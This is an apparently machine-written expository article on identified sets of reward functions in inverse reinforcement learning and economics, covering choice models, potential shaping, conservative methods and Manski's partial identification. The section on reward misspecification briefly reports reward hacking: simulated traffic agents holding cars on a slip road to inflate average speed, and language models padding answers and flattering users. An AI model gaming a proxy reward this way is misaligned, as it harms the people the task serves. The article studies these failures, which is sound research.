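# Identified sets of reward functions: does acting conservatively over every reward that fits human choices avoid reward misspecification?

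## The question and the terms it uses

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that uses people's behaviour to infer what they want. A program observes someone's choices, infers a reward function (a rule that scores states, actions or outcomes), and then acts to score well under that rule. Economists have long done much the same with utility functions, their counterpart to reward functions. Rawat and Rust survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The largest published application they know of is by Barnes and colleagues, who in 2024 fitted a reward function for route choice with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

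Choices rarely single out one reward function, though. A driver who takes the coast road may enjoy the view or dislike lorries, and the trip looks the same either way. When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), they noted that a large set of reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal. That set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, as Jordan Alexander notes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), because that reward makes all behaviour equally good.

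The identified set contains every reward function that would still fit the observed behaviour with unlimited data, under an assumed link between rewards and choices. Partial identification means that this set contains more than one reward function but not every possible one. A program could then pick one member and act on it, or look for behaviour that does tolerably well under every member. It is an open question whether the second, more conservative approach keeps the program from pursuing the wrong reward.

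### Rewards, policies and returns

Most work on the subject describes the world as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action in each state. In route planning, the states might be junctions and the actions the roads leading out of them. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the traveller got there.

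A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. Following one produces a sequence of states and actions, a trajectory, whose return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The expected return of a policy is the average of $G$ over the trajectories it produces, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return available.

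A policy's expected return is linear in the reward function. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) split the calculation into two steps. The first counts how often, with discounting, a policy passes through each transition. The second multiplies each count by that transition's reward and adds the results. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as minutes saved and scenery, the expected return is the same weighted sum of the policy's discounted feature totals. Each policy can therefore be described by one total per feature, so an example with two numbers per option can stand in for a whole planning problem.

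### From rewards to choices

A person's choices usually reach the program as demonstrations, in which the person carries out the task, or as comparisons, in which the person picks one of two options. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from chatbot training, in which a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a polite sample reply. The comparison pairs that reply with a curt one, which tells the student to say they are busy and let the professor deal with it, and records which of the two a human labeller prefers. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set of options, which consists of the two options shown in a comparison or every trajectory the person could have produced in a demonstration.

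To get from a choice back to a reward the program needs a choice model, an assumed link from a person's reward function to their observed choices. The simplest is optimal choice, under which the person always picks an option with the highest reward. If someone picks $c^*$ from a set $C$, then

$$r(c^*) \geq r(c) \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } C,$$

and the program discards every reward function that violates one of these inequalities. When the reward is linear in known features, each comparison cuts the space of possible weights along a flat boundary and removes everything on one side.

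People are less consistent than that, and often answer the same question differently on different days. Logit choice allows for this by making better options more likely rather than certain. For two options $a$ and $b$,

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{\beta r(a)}}{e^{\beta r(a)} + e^{\beta r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r(a) - r(b))}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ every option is equally likely to be chosen, and as $\beta$ grows, logit choice approaches optimal choice, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95 per cent of the time if its reward is higher by 3. In a Markov decision process, the same formula applies to the long-run value of each action, which is the expected return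 from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. Machine-learning papers often call logit choice Boltzmann rationality, or the Bradley-Terry model when it is applied to pairwise comparisons.

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the person perceives each option's reward plus a random disturbance and picks the option with the higher total. The disturbances are drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, which has a lopsided bell shape. Interpretations of the disturbance differ. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economic tradition the person chooses optimally given considerations the observer cannot see, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning the person directly prefers to act somewhat at random. Both interpretations give the same choice probabilities.

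Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that noisy logit comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones. Noiseless answers reveal only which option has the higher reward, while the rate at which people choose the lower-reward option also reveals the size of the difference. This extra information is only as reliable as the assumption that human noise has exactly the logit form. Even if that assumption holds, some ambiguity remains, because adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a given prompt changes no choice probability. Zeng and colleagues therefore need to fix the reward of one reference reply to make the best-fitting reward unique. Comparisons also determine reward differences only among the kinds of reply that labellers saw. *A Survey of Reinforcement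 Learning For Economics* (2026) gives this limit as one reason to regard the rewards behind today's language models as partially identified.

### An example with two features

Suppose every option has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the person's reward is

$$r = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2$$

with an unknown weight $w$ somewhere between 0 and 1. The program watches two choices and assumes optimal choice.

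The person first picks (1, 5) over (3, 2). The chosen option is worth $5 - 4w$ and the rejected one $2 + w$, so $w$ is at most 0.6. They then pick (4, 1) over (2, 2), so $1 + 3w$ is at least 2 and $w$ is at least 1/3. Every weight in the interval [1/3, 0.6] explains both choices, and this interval is the identified set. Asking the same two questions again would not narrow it, because a person who chooses optimally would give the same answers. A confidence set, by contrast, contains the rewards that a finite sample has not ruled out, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

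Researchers commonly choose one representative reward from such a set. Ng and Russell suggested the reward that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses a related rule and picks the reward with the widest gap between the demonstrators and a deliberately poor baseline policy. For the two choices above, a rule of this sort could maximise the total gap between chosen and rejected options. The gaps are $3 - 5w$ and $3w - 1$, so their sum is $2 - 2w$, which is largest at $w = 1/3$, the smallest weight in the set.

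Now three new options come up:

| Option | Reward if $w = 1/3$ | Reward if $w = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| P = (12, 0) | 4 | 7.2 |
| Q = (0, 9) | 6 | 3.6 |
| R = (4.5, 4.5) | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The program takes Q. If $w$ is really 0.6, the person gets 3.6 where P would have given them 7.2, a loss of 3.6. This shortfall from the best choice under a given reward is the program's regret. If the program had used 0.6 instead, it would have taken P, with a regret of 2 if the true weight were 1/3. The two observed choices don't favour either end of the interval. Every weight in the set fits those choices, so the ambiguity was harmless while the program only had to reproduce them, but it matters once the options change. A program that uses a single weight will also never take R, because R gives 4.5 whatever $w$ is, and for each weight in the set either P or Q gives more.

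### Two ways to be wrong

The program that took Q suffered from reward misspecification, meaning that it optimised a reward function that differs from the true one in a way that changes which policy is best. Doubling all rewards, by contrast, changes no decision, and a program that believed $w = 0.5$ when the truth was 0.6 would still correctly take P. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use a stricter definition, under which a reward is misspecified if it fails to preserve the true order of preference among outputs. They trace familiar faults of language models, such as padding answers and flattering the user, to training on rewards that are misspecified in this sense.

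Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) produced such failures on purpose in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks, and in five cases the true reward fell when they trained agents on the flawed one. In a traffic simulation, they rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Small models learned to merge onto the motorway with little disruption, but larger models held their cars on the slip road, which kept the average speed up and left the passengers stuck. A wrong $w$ is an example of what Pan and colleagues call "misweighting", where a reward contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions.

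Choice-model misspecification is a different error, in which the program uses a choice model that does not describe how the person chooses. The program therefore misinterprets the evidence before it picks a member of the set. Suppose a person with $w = 0.7$ follows logit choice with $\beta = 1$. They slightly prefer (3, 2) to (1, 5), but will pick (1, 5) about 38 per cent of the time. A program that assumes optimal choice and observes this pick once correctly derives from that assumption that $w$ is at most 0.6, so its set leaves out the true weight.

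Assuming logit choice can also mislead. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers labellers who split evenly between two answers because the flaw in one is hard to notice. Under a logit model, the even split implies that the answers are about equally good.

Either error can occur without the other. A program with the right choice model may still choose the wrong reward from the set, and one with a wrong choice model may happen to choose a reward with the same best policy as the true one.

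### The case for conservatism

Conservative methods try to avoid the program's mistake with Q, which was to act on one reward function in the set when another was true. They choose a policy by its performance across the whole set, for instance by its lowest value (maximin) or its largest regret (minimax regret). Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) argue for this approach in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They derive their set from an imperfect, designer-supplied reward rather than from human choices. The set contains every reward function that has a given correlation with the supplied reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, and they train an agent against the worst of these functions. They prove a lower bound on how much the agent improves on the reference policy under the true reward.

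The argument that conservatism avoids reward misspecification needs four premises, and the sections that follow test them.

1. **The true reward is in the set.** Liu and colleagues' theorem begins by supposing so. In the example, the person's weight must really lie between 1/3 and 0.6, and the two features must be all that the person cares about.

2. **The chosen rule gives a bound that holds for every member of the set.** The program can then promise a minimum value, or a maximum regret, without knowing which member is true.

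3. **The bound is strong enough to be useful.** A promise that the person will get at least 0 is true of P, Q and R under every weight, and worthless. Regret bounds can be just as empty: *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) constructs problems in which, if nothing limits the size of the rewards, every policy has infinite worst-case regret and the rule cannot tell one policy from another.

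4. **The set can be estimated and optimised over in practice.** Two lines of algebra were enough for a single unknown weight. The Google Maps reward has 360 million parameters. Fitting even one reward function usually means solving the decision process again for each candidate, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. A conservative method has to search over policies and over the set of rewards as well.

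## The set of rewards that explain a policy

The interval of weights in the earlier example came from two isolated choices. In a Markov decision process, each action also affects which states come next, so an observer has to consider what the whole policy implies about the reward. Ng and Russell showed that if a person always chooses optimally, their policy implies a list of linear inequalities that the reward must satisfy.

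### From the Bellman equation to a list of inequalities

Suppose there are $m$ states and the reward depends only on the current state. The column vector $R$ lists the reward for each state. For each action $a$, row $i$ of the matrix $P_a$ gives the probability of each next state after taking $a$ in state $i$, so every row sums to 1. Suppose also that the person takes action $a_1$ in every state. This assumption loses no generality, as Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, because the observer can relabel the actions in each state so that $a_1$ is whatever the person does there.

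Let $V$ list the expected return of this policy from each state. The return from a state is the reward there plus the discounted return from wherever $a_1$ leads, which gives the Bellman equation:

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$$

Moving the $V$ terms to one side and inverting gives

$$V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because $\gamma$ is below 1. It equals $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$, so its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $j$ by someone who starts in state $i$.

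A policy is optimal exactly when nobody can gain by taking a different action once and then going back to the policy. Every action taken in a given state collects the same immediate reward, so the comparison depends only on the next state. Taking $a_1$ must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to:

$$P_{a_1} V \geq P_a V \quad \text{for every } a \neq a_1$$

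This holds entry by entry, once for each state. Substituting the expression for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's theorem. The policy is optimal if and only if

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \geq 0 \quad \text{for every } a \neq a_1.$$

With $k$ actions, there are $m(k-1)$ inequalities. The observer knows everything in them except $R$, and the identified set contains every $R$ that satisfies all of them.

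A constant reward always fits the policy. If every state has reward $c$, every entry of $V$ is $c/(1-\gamma)$. The rows of $P_{a_1}$ and $P_a$ each sum to 1, so both matrices leave $V$ unchanged and $(P_{a_1} - P_a)V = 0$. The zero reward is the case $c = 0$. Multiplying any reward in the set by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, gives another reward in the set. The set therefore contains arbitrarily large rewards, so worst-case regret can be infinite if the rewards are not bounded.

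If the reward can depend on the action as well as the state, any behaviour also has a non-trivial explanation. When the person's policy is deterministic, a reward of 1 for the action they take in each state and 0 for all others makes that policy the only optimal one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves more generally that every policy, in every environment, is optimal under some reward function. An observer who watches a single environment and assumes only that the person is optimal can therefore never find a policy that contradicts the assumption.

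### A case with two states

Let $a_1$ lead to state 1 and $a_2$ to state 2, wherever the person starts. Someone who always takes $a_1$ gets $V_1 = r_1/(1-\gamma)$ from state 1 and $V_2 = r_2 + \gamma V_1$ from state 2. The theorem requires $V_1 \geq V_2$, and

$$V_1 - V_2 = (1-\gamma)V_1 - r_2 = r_1 - r_2.$$

Always taking $a_1$ is therefore optimal exactly when $r_1$ is at least $r_2$, whatever the discount factor. The rewards (1, 0), (100, 0), (0, −5) and (0, 0) all meet this condition, and respectively describe someone who mildly likes state 1, someone who craves it, someone who wants to avoid state 2, and someone who doesn't care. All four could produce the same record of behaviour, however long it runs.

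Now suppose $a_1$ becomes unavailable and the program must choose between state 2 and a third state known to be worth −1. Under (1, 0) it should choose state 2, and under (0, −5) it should choose the third state.

An observer who sees only trajectories has less information, because an optimal person may never enter some states. Skalse and colleagues showed that the reward in those unvisited states can vary greatly, as long as it doesn't make entering them worthwhile.

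### Breaking the tie

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell choose the reward that maximises the margin by which $a_1$ beats the next-best action, summed over all states. From this sum they subtract a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. A cap $R_{\max}$ on each state's reward stops the margin from growing without limit. The problem is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly.

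In the two-state case the program would maximise

$$2(r_1 - r_2) - \lambda(|r_1| + |r_2|).$$

The answer is $(R_{\max}, -R_{\max})$ if $\lambda$ is below 2 and (0, 0) if it is above 2. With a cap of 100 and a small penalty, the program would assign rewards of 100 to state 1 and −100 to state 2 for a person whose true reward is (1, 0). Zhu and colleagues derive the general value of $\lambda$ at which the answer becomes zero, and suggest choosing a value just below it to get the simplest nontrivial reward. They advise users to set the cap to any positive number.

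The inequalities already contain everything that the policy reveals about the reward, so the margin and the penalty add no evidence and only rank rewards that fit equally well. Preferring a wide margin amounts to assuming that people feel strongly about what they do, and penalising size amounts to assuming that few states matter to them.

Those assumptions may suit a particular task. Zhu and colleagues tried the method on a 16 by 16 grid where moves did not always go as intended. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, on a scale where 1 means the two are proportional and a random guess scores about 0. Its optimal actions matched the true ones in 94 per cent of squares. In the other 6 per cent, the demonstrated action presumably tied with another, since the constraints force it to be among the best. One grid is weak evidence that the same assumptions would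 suit human motives.

The set can also contain little of use. Zhu and colleagues describe an experimental animal that pursues one subgoal after another, so its actions conflict when taken together. The only reward that explains all of them is likely to be the zero reward. They therefore split the record of actions at the points where the goal changes and fit a separate reward to each piece, which requires knowing or estimating where those points are.

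### What logit choice leaves open

As with comparisons, the frequencies of a logit chooser's actions carry extra information. The usual version of logit choice for sequences of decisions is entropy-regularised choice, in which the person maximises expected return plus a bonus for keeping their actions varied. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that choices can't separate the size of the rewards from the reliability $\beta$, so researchers conventionally set $\beta = 1$. The model is then

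$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, $Q$ is the long-run value of an action, and $V(s)$ is the logarithm of the sum of $e^{Q(s,a)}$ over all actions.

In the two-state case, the log-odds of $a_1$ over $a_2$ are $\gamma(r_1 - r_2)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward (1, 0) implies that the person takes $a_1$ 71 per cent of the time, (0, −5) implies 99 per cent, and (0, 0) implies an even split. Choice frequencies can therefore distinguish rewards that would be indistinguishable if the person always chose optimally. They determine the rewards up to a constant added to both states' rewards, but that is because rewards in this example depend only on the state.

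Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what remains when the reward may depend on the action too. Taking logarithms of the choice rule and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, but not $V$. Cao and colleagues proved that any function of the state can replace it. Each choice yields exactly one reward, which reproduces the observed policy exactly. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $m$ states and $k$ actions there are $mk$ rewards to find, but the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only $m(k-1)$ independent numbers, leaving $m$ free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions,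 where the reward is also free on any part of the environment that the policy never reaches.

This freedom is known as potential shaping. Given any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, the shaped reward is

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Each step's reward now includes a bonus for the state it enters and a penalty for the state it leaves. Along a trajectory, the discounted bonuses and penalties cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy's return changes by this same amount, so the differences between policies' returns stay the same. According to Cao and colleagues, the ambiguity arises because an action's long-run value combines its immediate reward with the value of the states it leads to, and behaviour in one environment reveals only the total.

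Setting $V$ to zero everywhere gives an especially simple member of the set, $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that this reward fits the policy. Under this reward, actions the person takes more often have higher reward, and the person needs no foresight. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted in much the same way.

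### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues offer a test for whether ambiguity about the reward matters. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all rewards that would produce the same data also give the same answer to the question at hand, and harmful otherwise. The test applies to any pairing of a data source with a use, so the same data can be sufficient for one use and inadequate for another.

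Finding an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from is easy by this standard. Potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so a program can pick any reward that fits a logit chooser and still plan correctly. Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues studied are sufficient for this task. Noiseless comparisons between trajectories are not, because they show only which trajectory is better, and a planner facing uncertain outcomes also needs to know by how much. Van der Laan and colleagues show that even the log-policy reward gives the correct difference in expected return between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same.

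For example, a traveller leaves home every morning by one of two roads. The left road leads to a town and the right road to a village, and the day ends on arrival. The discount factor is 0.9, and the traveller takes the left road on 86 per cent of mornings. Each row of the following table is a reward that explains these choices.

| Explanation | Taking the left road | Taking the right road | Being in the town | Being in the village |
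|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the town | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Likes the left road | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log of the policy | −0.15 | −1.95 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the left road is worth 1.8 more in the long run, which is the town's reward of 2 discounted by one step. Shaping the first row with a potential of 2 on the town and 0 elsewhere gives the second row, where the reward is on the road instead of the town.

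Then a diversion swaps the two destinations. A traveller who likes the town should now turn right. A program that learned either of the other two rewards planned correctly before the diversion, but it will now send them left to the village, and they will lose the full 1.8.

The potential alone does not cause the problem. Cao and colleagues recall a 1999 theorem by Ng and co-authors that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, provided the bonus depends on where the traveller actually arrives. If the program had recorded 1.8 as a bonus for reaching the town, the bonus would have moved to the right road along with the town. The program instead recorded it as a bonus for taking the left road, which fit the original mornings equally well.

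If the reward can depend on the next state, rewards that fit the same choices can also diverge when the transition probabilities change. Suppose a ferry goes to one of two islands with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for each island fit the traveller's use of the ferry exactly as well as 10 for one and −8 for the other, because both average 1. If the ferry starts going to the second island nine times in ten, the average stays at 1 under the first explanation and drops to −6.2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Wherever the transition probabilities have changed, for any chosen value, some reward fits the old data perfectly and has that expected value in the new environment. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, this redistribution is impossible and only the ambiguity from shaping remains.

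### Which predictions economists can trust

Economists faced the same problem when they used estimated preferences to forecast the effects of a policy change (a "counterfactual"). Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, call a counterfactual identified when every payoff function that fits the data predicts the same response, so the payoff function itself need not be known. Their models leave one free payoff for each state, the same number that Cao and colleagues found.

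Behaviour after a change is identified if the change adds a known amount to payoffs or removes an action. It is generally not identified if the change alters the transition probabilities, scales some payoffs by a percentage, or gives one group the payoffs of another. The next table uses the traveller example to show why, giving the share of mornings on which each explanation predicts the left road.

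| Change | Likes the town | Likes the left road | Log of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| A toll of 1 on the left road | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| The roads swap destinations | 14% | 86% | 86% |
| The town's reward doubles | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| The discount factor falls to 0.5 | 73% | 86% | 86% |

If two rewards differ only by shaping, subtracting the same known toll from both leaves that difference unchanged. Doubling the town's reward can change the difference, because rewards that explain the policy can place different shares of the 1.8 there, and doubling applies to whatever share each one places.

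Researchers often fix the free payoffs by setting some of them to zero. In Kalouptsidi and colleagues' model of firms that enter and leave a market, a researcher who sets fixed costs to zero overestimates profits, and must then overestimate entry costs and scrap values to match the observed entries and exits. The model still reproduces past behaviour perfectly. But when the researcher simulates a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs, the inflated estimates make repeated entry and exit profitable, so the forecast overstates turnover and welfare. If the researcher sets scrap values to zero instead, the predicted effect can have the wrong direction as well as the wrong size.

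Real data on American farmland produced a similar split. An earlier model set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues rejected those restrictions using land resale prices. The old and new estimates agreed on how land use would respond in the long run to higher crop returns, which is an identified counterfactual. But they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax would cause.

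Stronger assumptions about the form of the payoffs can settle many forecasts that the data alone cannot, as long as the assumptions are correct. Welfare is harder to forecast than behaviour, because identifying behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for identifying welfare. In a later paper, *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues conclude that the data settle only a narrow set of counterfactuals exactly. In the tradition of the econometrician Charles Manski, they study how much one can learn about the others.

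### What makes the set smaller

Another thousand mornings of observation would make the 86 per cent more precise but would not rule out any of the three explanations. We could distinguish them by watching the traveller after the diversion. Before the diversion, the left road's own advantage plus 0.9 times the town's advantage over the village equals 1.8. If the traveller takes the left road on 14 per cent of mornings afterwards, the road's own advantage minus 0.9 times the town's advantage equals −1.8. Together, the two equations give an advantage of 0 for the road and 2 for the town. A change in the traveller's patience would also distinguish the explanations, because they predict different choices after such a change.

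Cao and colleagues proved a general version for entropy-regularised choice. If an observer sees policies for the same reward under two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, that differ enough in their effects, then either exactly one reward fits both policies, up to an added constant, or none does. If none does, at least one assumption is wrong, which a single environment could not have revealed. The effects differ enough when a system of $mk$ linear equations in $2m$ unknowns has no solutions beyond those in which one of the two unknown functions is constant. When the environments are nearly alike, the system is close to having other solutions, and small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

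Deadlines can provide the variation within a single environment. If the reward stays the same at every step, the person's behaviour changes as the deadline approaches, because less future reward remains to weigh against immediate reward. Cao and colleagues show that this change can also identify the reward up to a constant, if the payoff at the deadline is known and the available actions spread the person's time over the states in sufficiently varied ways.

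A learner can rule out more rewards if it can choose the environments in which it observes a person. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies a learner that places a person who acts optimally in a series of environments. Each environment adds its own Ng and Russell inequalities, and the learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy all of them. If the learner can set any transition probabilities, it can recover the reward as fully as possible with a number of environments that grows only logarithmically. If it must choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to optimal.

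Two ambiguities remain however many environments the person is observed in. The first is that adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, doesn't change behaviour in any environment. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. The second is that a reward of zero everywhere fits the results of every experiment with an optimal chooser, because an indifferent person might do anything, including what someone with strong preferences would do. Amin and Singh therefore promise a correct answer only when the true reward is not constant. If it is constant, the person is indifferent to what happens, so a wrong answer does them no harm.

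In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) add a known reward for each task to the person's unknown reward, which stays the same across tasks. For example, a car might receive a known reward for parking, while the driver's unstated standards of courtesy apply to every task. Measuring the unknown reward against the known ones fixes its scale, so only the added constant remains ambiguous.

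Their method for a learner who chooses the tasks is a binary search. In each state the person can stay or move to a reference state worth 0, and the learner adds a known amount to the person's own reward for staying. The total is at least 0 if the person stays and at most 0 if they leave. Each choice halves the range of possible values for that state's reward, and one demonstration shows the person's choice in every state. For rewards between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations locate all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

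Few programs get to arrange the world like this. Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. The program proposes a policy for each task, and the person steps in with an optimal demonstration only if the proposal falls short by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The program keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake yields an inequality that cuts the ellipsoid through the middle, and the program then draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the half that contains the true reward. With $d$ unknown weights, the number of mistakes can never exceed

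$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1, this is about 1,065. In the worst case, every algorithm makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$.

The guarantee covers only mistakes, so the program may never learn the reward. If the same task with no added payment comes up every day, the program copies the first demonstration, makes no further mistakes and learns nothing more. Varying the payments in a fixed environment doesn't always help. If every policy visits some combination of states equally often, no payment will reveal how much the person values that combination.

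The proof also assumes that the true reward is in the starting set and that the person demonstrates optimally, since one bad demonstration could permanently remove the true reward from the set. The bound limits how many mistakes the program makes, but not how much harm each one does. Because the program acts on the central reward, it takes the same kind of gamble on each unfamiliar task as the program that chose Q.

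## Identified sets of preferences in economics

Amin and colleagues' program could set a person new tasks, or at least wait for a correction after each mistake. Economists can seldom do either. They usually have a record of what many people did, often with one choice per person, and must predict what those people would do under a new price or tax. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes identification as the defining challenge of such work, whereas researchers in reinforcement learning usually have a simulator and are limited first by computing power. Since the late 1980s, the econometrician Charles Manski has studied how much economists can learn from such records under weak assumptions.

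### Data, assumptions and conclusions

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, sums up the logic of empirical research in one line:

$$\text{assumptions} + \text{data} \rightarrow \text{conclusions}$$

Conclusions drawn from sound data can still be imprecise for two reasons. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they would rather have longer holidays or higher pay. Of these, 800 answer, and 60 per cent of them choose longer holidays. The first reason is sampling error, the chance variation in who gets asked, which could move that result by about three percentage points either way. A sample of a million would cut this error to about a tenth of a point.

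The 200 people who didn't answer are a different problem. The share of the sample that prefers holidays is 48 per cent if they all want higher pay and 68 per cent if they all want holidays. Interviewing a million people wouldn't narrow this interval if a fifth of them still refused to answer. A problem that persists however large the sample grows is called an identification problem. The economist Tjalling Koopmans formalised the distinction in 1949 by asking what researchers could conclude if they knew the exact probability distribution of their observations, which no finite sample can give them.

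The pollster could get a single figure, 60 per cent, by assuming that the people who refused have the same tastes as those who answered. Nothing in the poll data can confirm or contradict this assumption. A weaker assumption, that at least a quarter of those who refused prefer holidays, gives 53 to 68 per cent. Manski's law of decreasing credibility describes the trade-off: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." The law gives no way to measure credibility, and Manski accepts that the concept may have no deep definition.

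A conservative program faces the same trade-off. Weak assumptions about how people choose make the program's set more likely to contain the true reward, but they also make the set larger, which weakens the program's guarantees.

For most of the twentieth century, economists looked for assumptions strong enough to give a single answer. They saw a single answer as a prerequisite for meaningful statistics, according to *Econometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2019). *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes the approach that Manski and others developed instead. The researcher first works out what the data imply with almost no assumptions, then adds assumptions step by step and reports how much each one shrinks the set of possible answers.

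### From one consumer to a mixture of rankings

Paul Samuelson began the study of revealed preference in 1938. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal that they prefer the first. Sydney Afriat (1967) and Hal Varian (1982) extended the idea to a series of purchases by the same consumer at different prices. They assumed that preferences are consistent and that more is better, and derived bounds on what the consumer would buy at new prices. Observing the consumer's choices under another budget can tighten these bounds. Preferences that fit a shopper's purchases must satisfy their inequalities, just as reward functions that make a policy optimal must satisfy Ng and Russell's.

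Most data cover many people, who may want different things. Economists therefore use random utility models, in which each person picks the option they rank highest but rankings vary across the population. Manski's *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities* (2007) turned this idea into a general method of prediction.

In a textbook problem, half of a town's travellers drive and half take a blue bus. The task is to predict how many will still drive after the town adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. The first step is to list every possible ranking of the three options.

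| Share of travellers | Ranking, best first | Choice now | Choice with the red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_1$ | Car, blue, red | Car | Car |
| $\pi_2$ | Car, red, blue | Car | Car |
| $\pi_3$ | Red, car, blue | Car | Red |
| $\pi_4$ | Blue, car, red | Blue | Blue |
| $\pi_5$ | Blue, red, car | Blue | Blue |
| $\pi_6$ | Red, blue, car | Blue | Red |

The second step is to treat the population as an unknown mixture of these rankings. The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1. Since half of travellers now drive,

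$$\pi_1 + \pi_2 + \pi_3 = 0.5.$$

Each observed choice share gives a linear equation, in which the population shares of the rankings that would lead to that choice add up to the observed share. The identified set contains all mixtures of rankings that satisfy these equations. Its members are distributions of preferences across a population, whereas the members of Ng and Russell's set are reward functions for one person.

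The last step is to predict the future share of drivers, $\pi_1 + \pi_2$. This is also linear in the unknown shares, so two linear programmes give its lowest and highest values over the set. The highest is 50 per cent, if nobody has the third ranking. The lowest is zero, if every current driver has that ranking and would switch to a red bus. Any value in between is possible.

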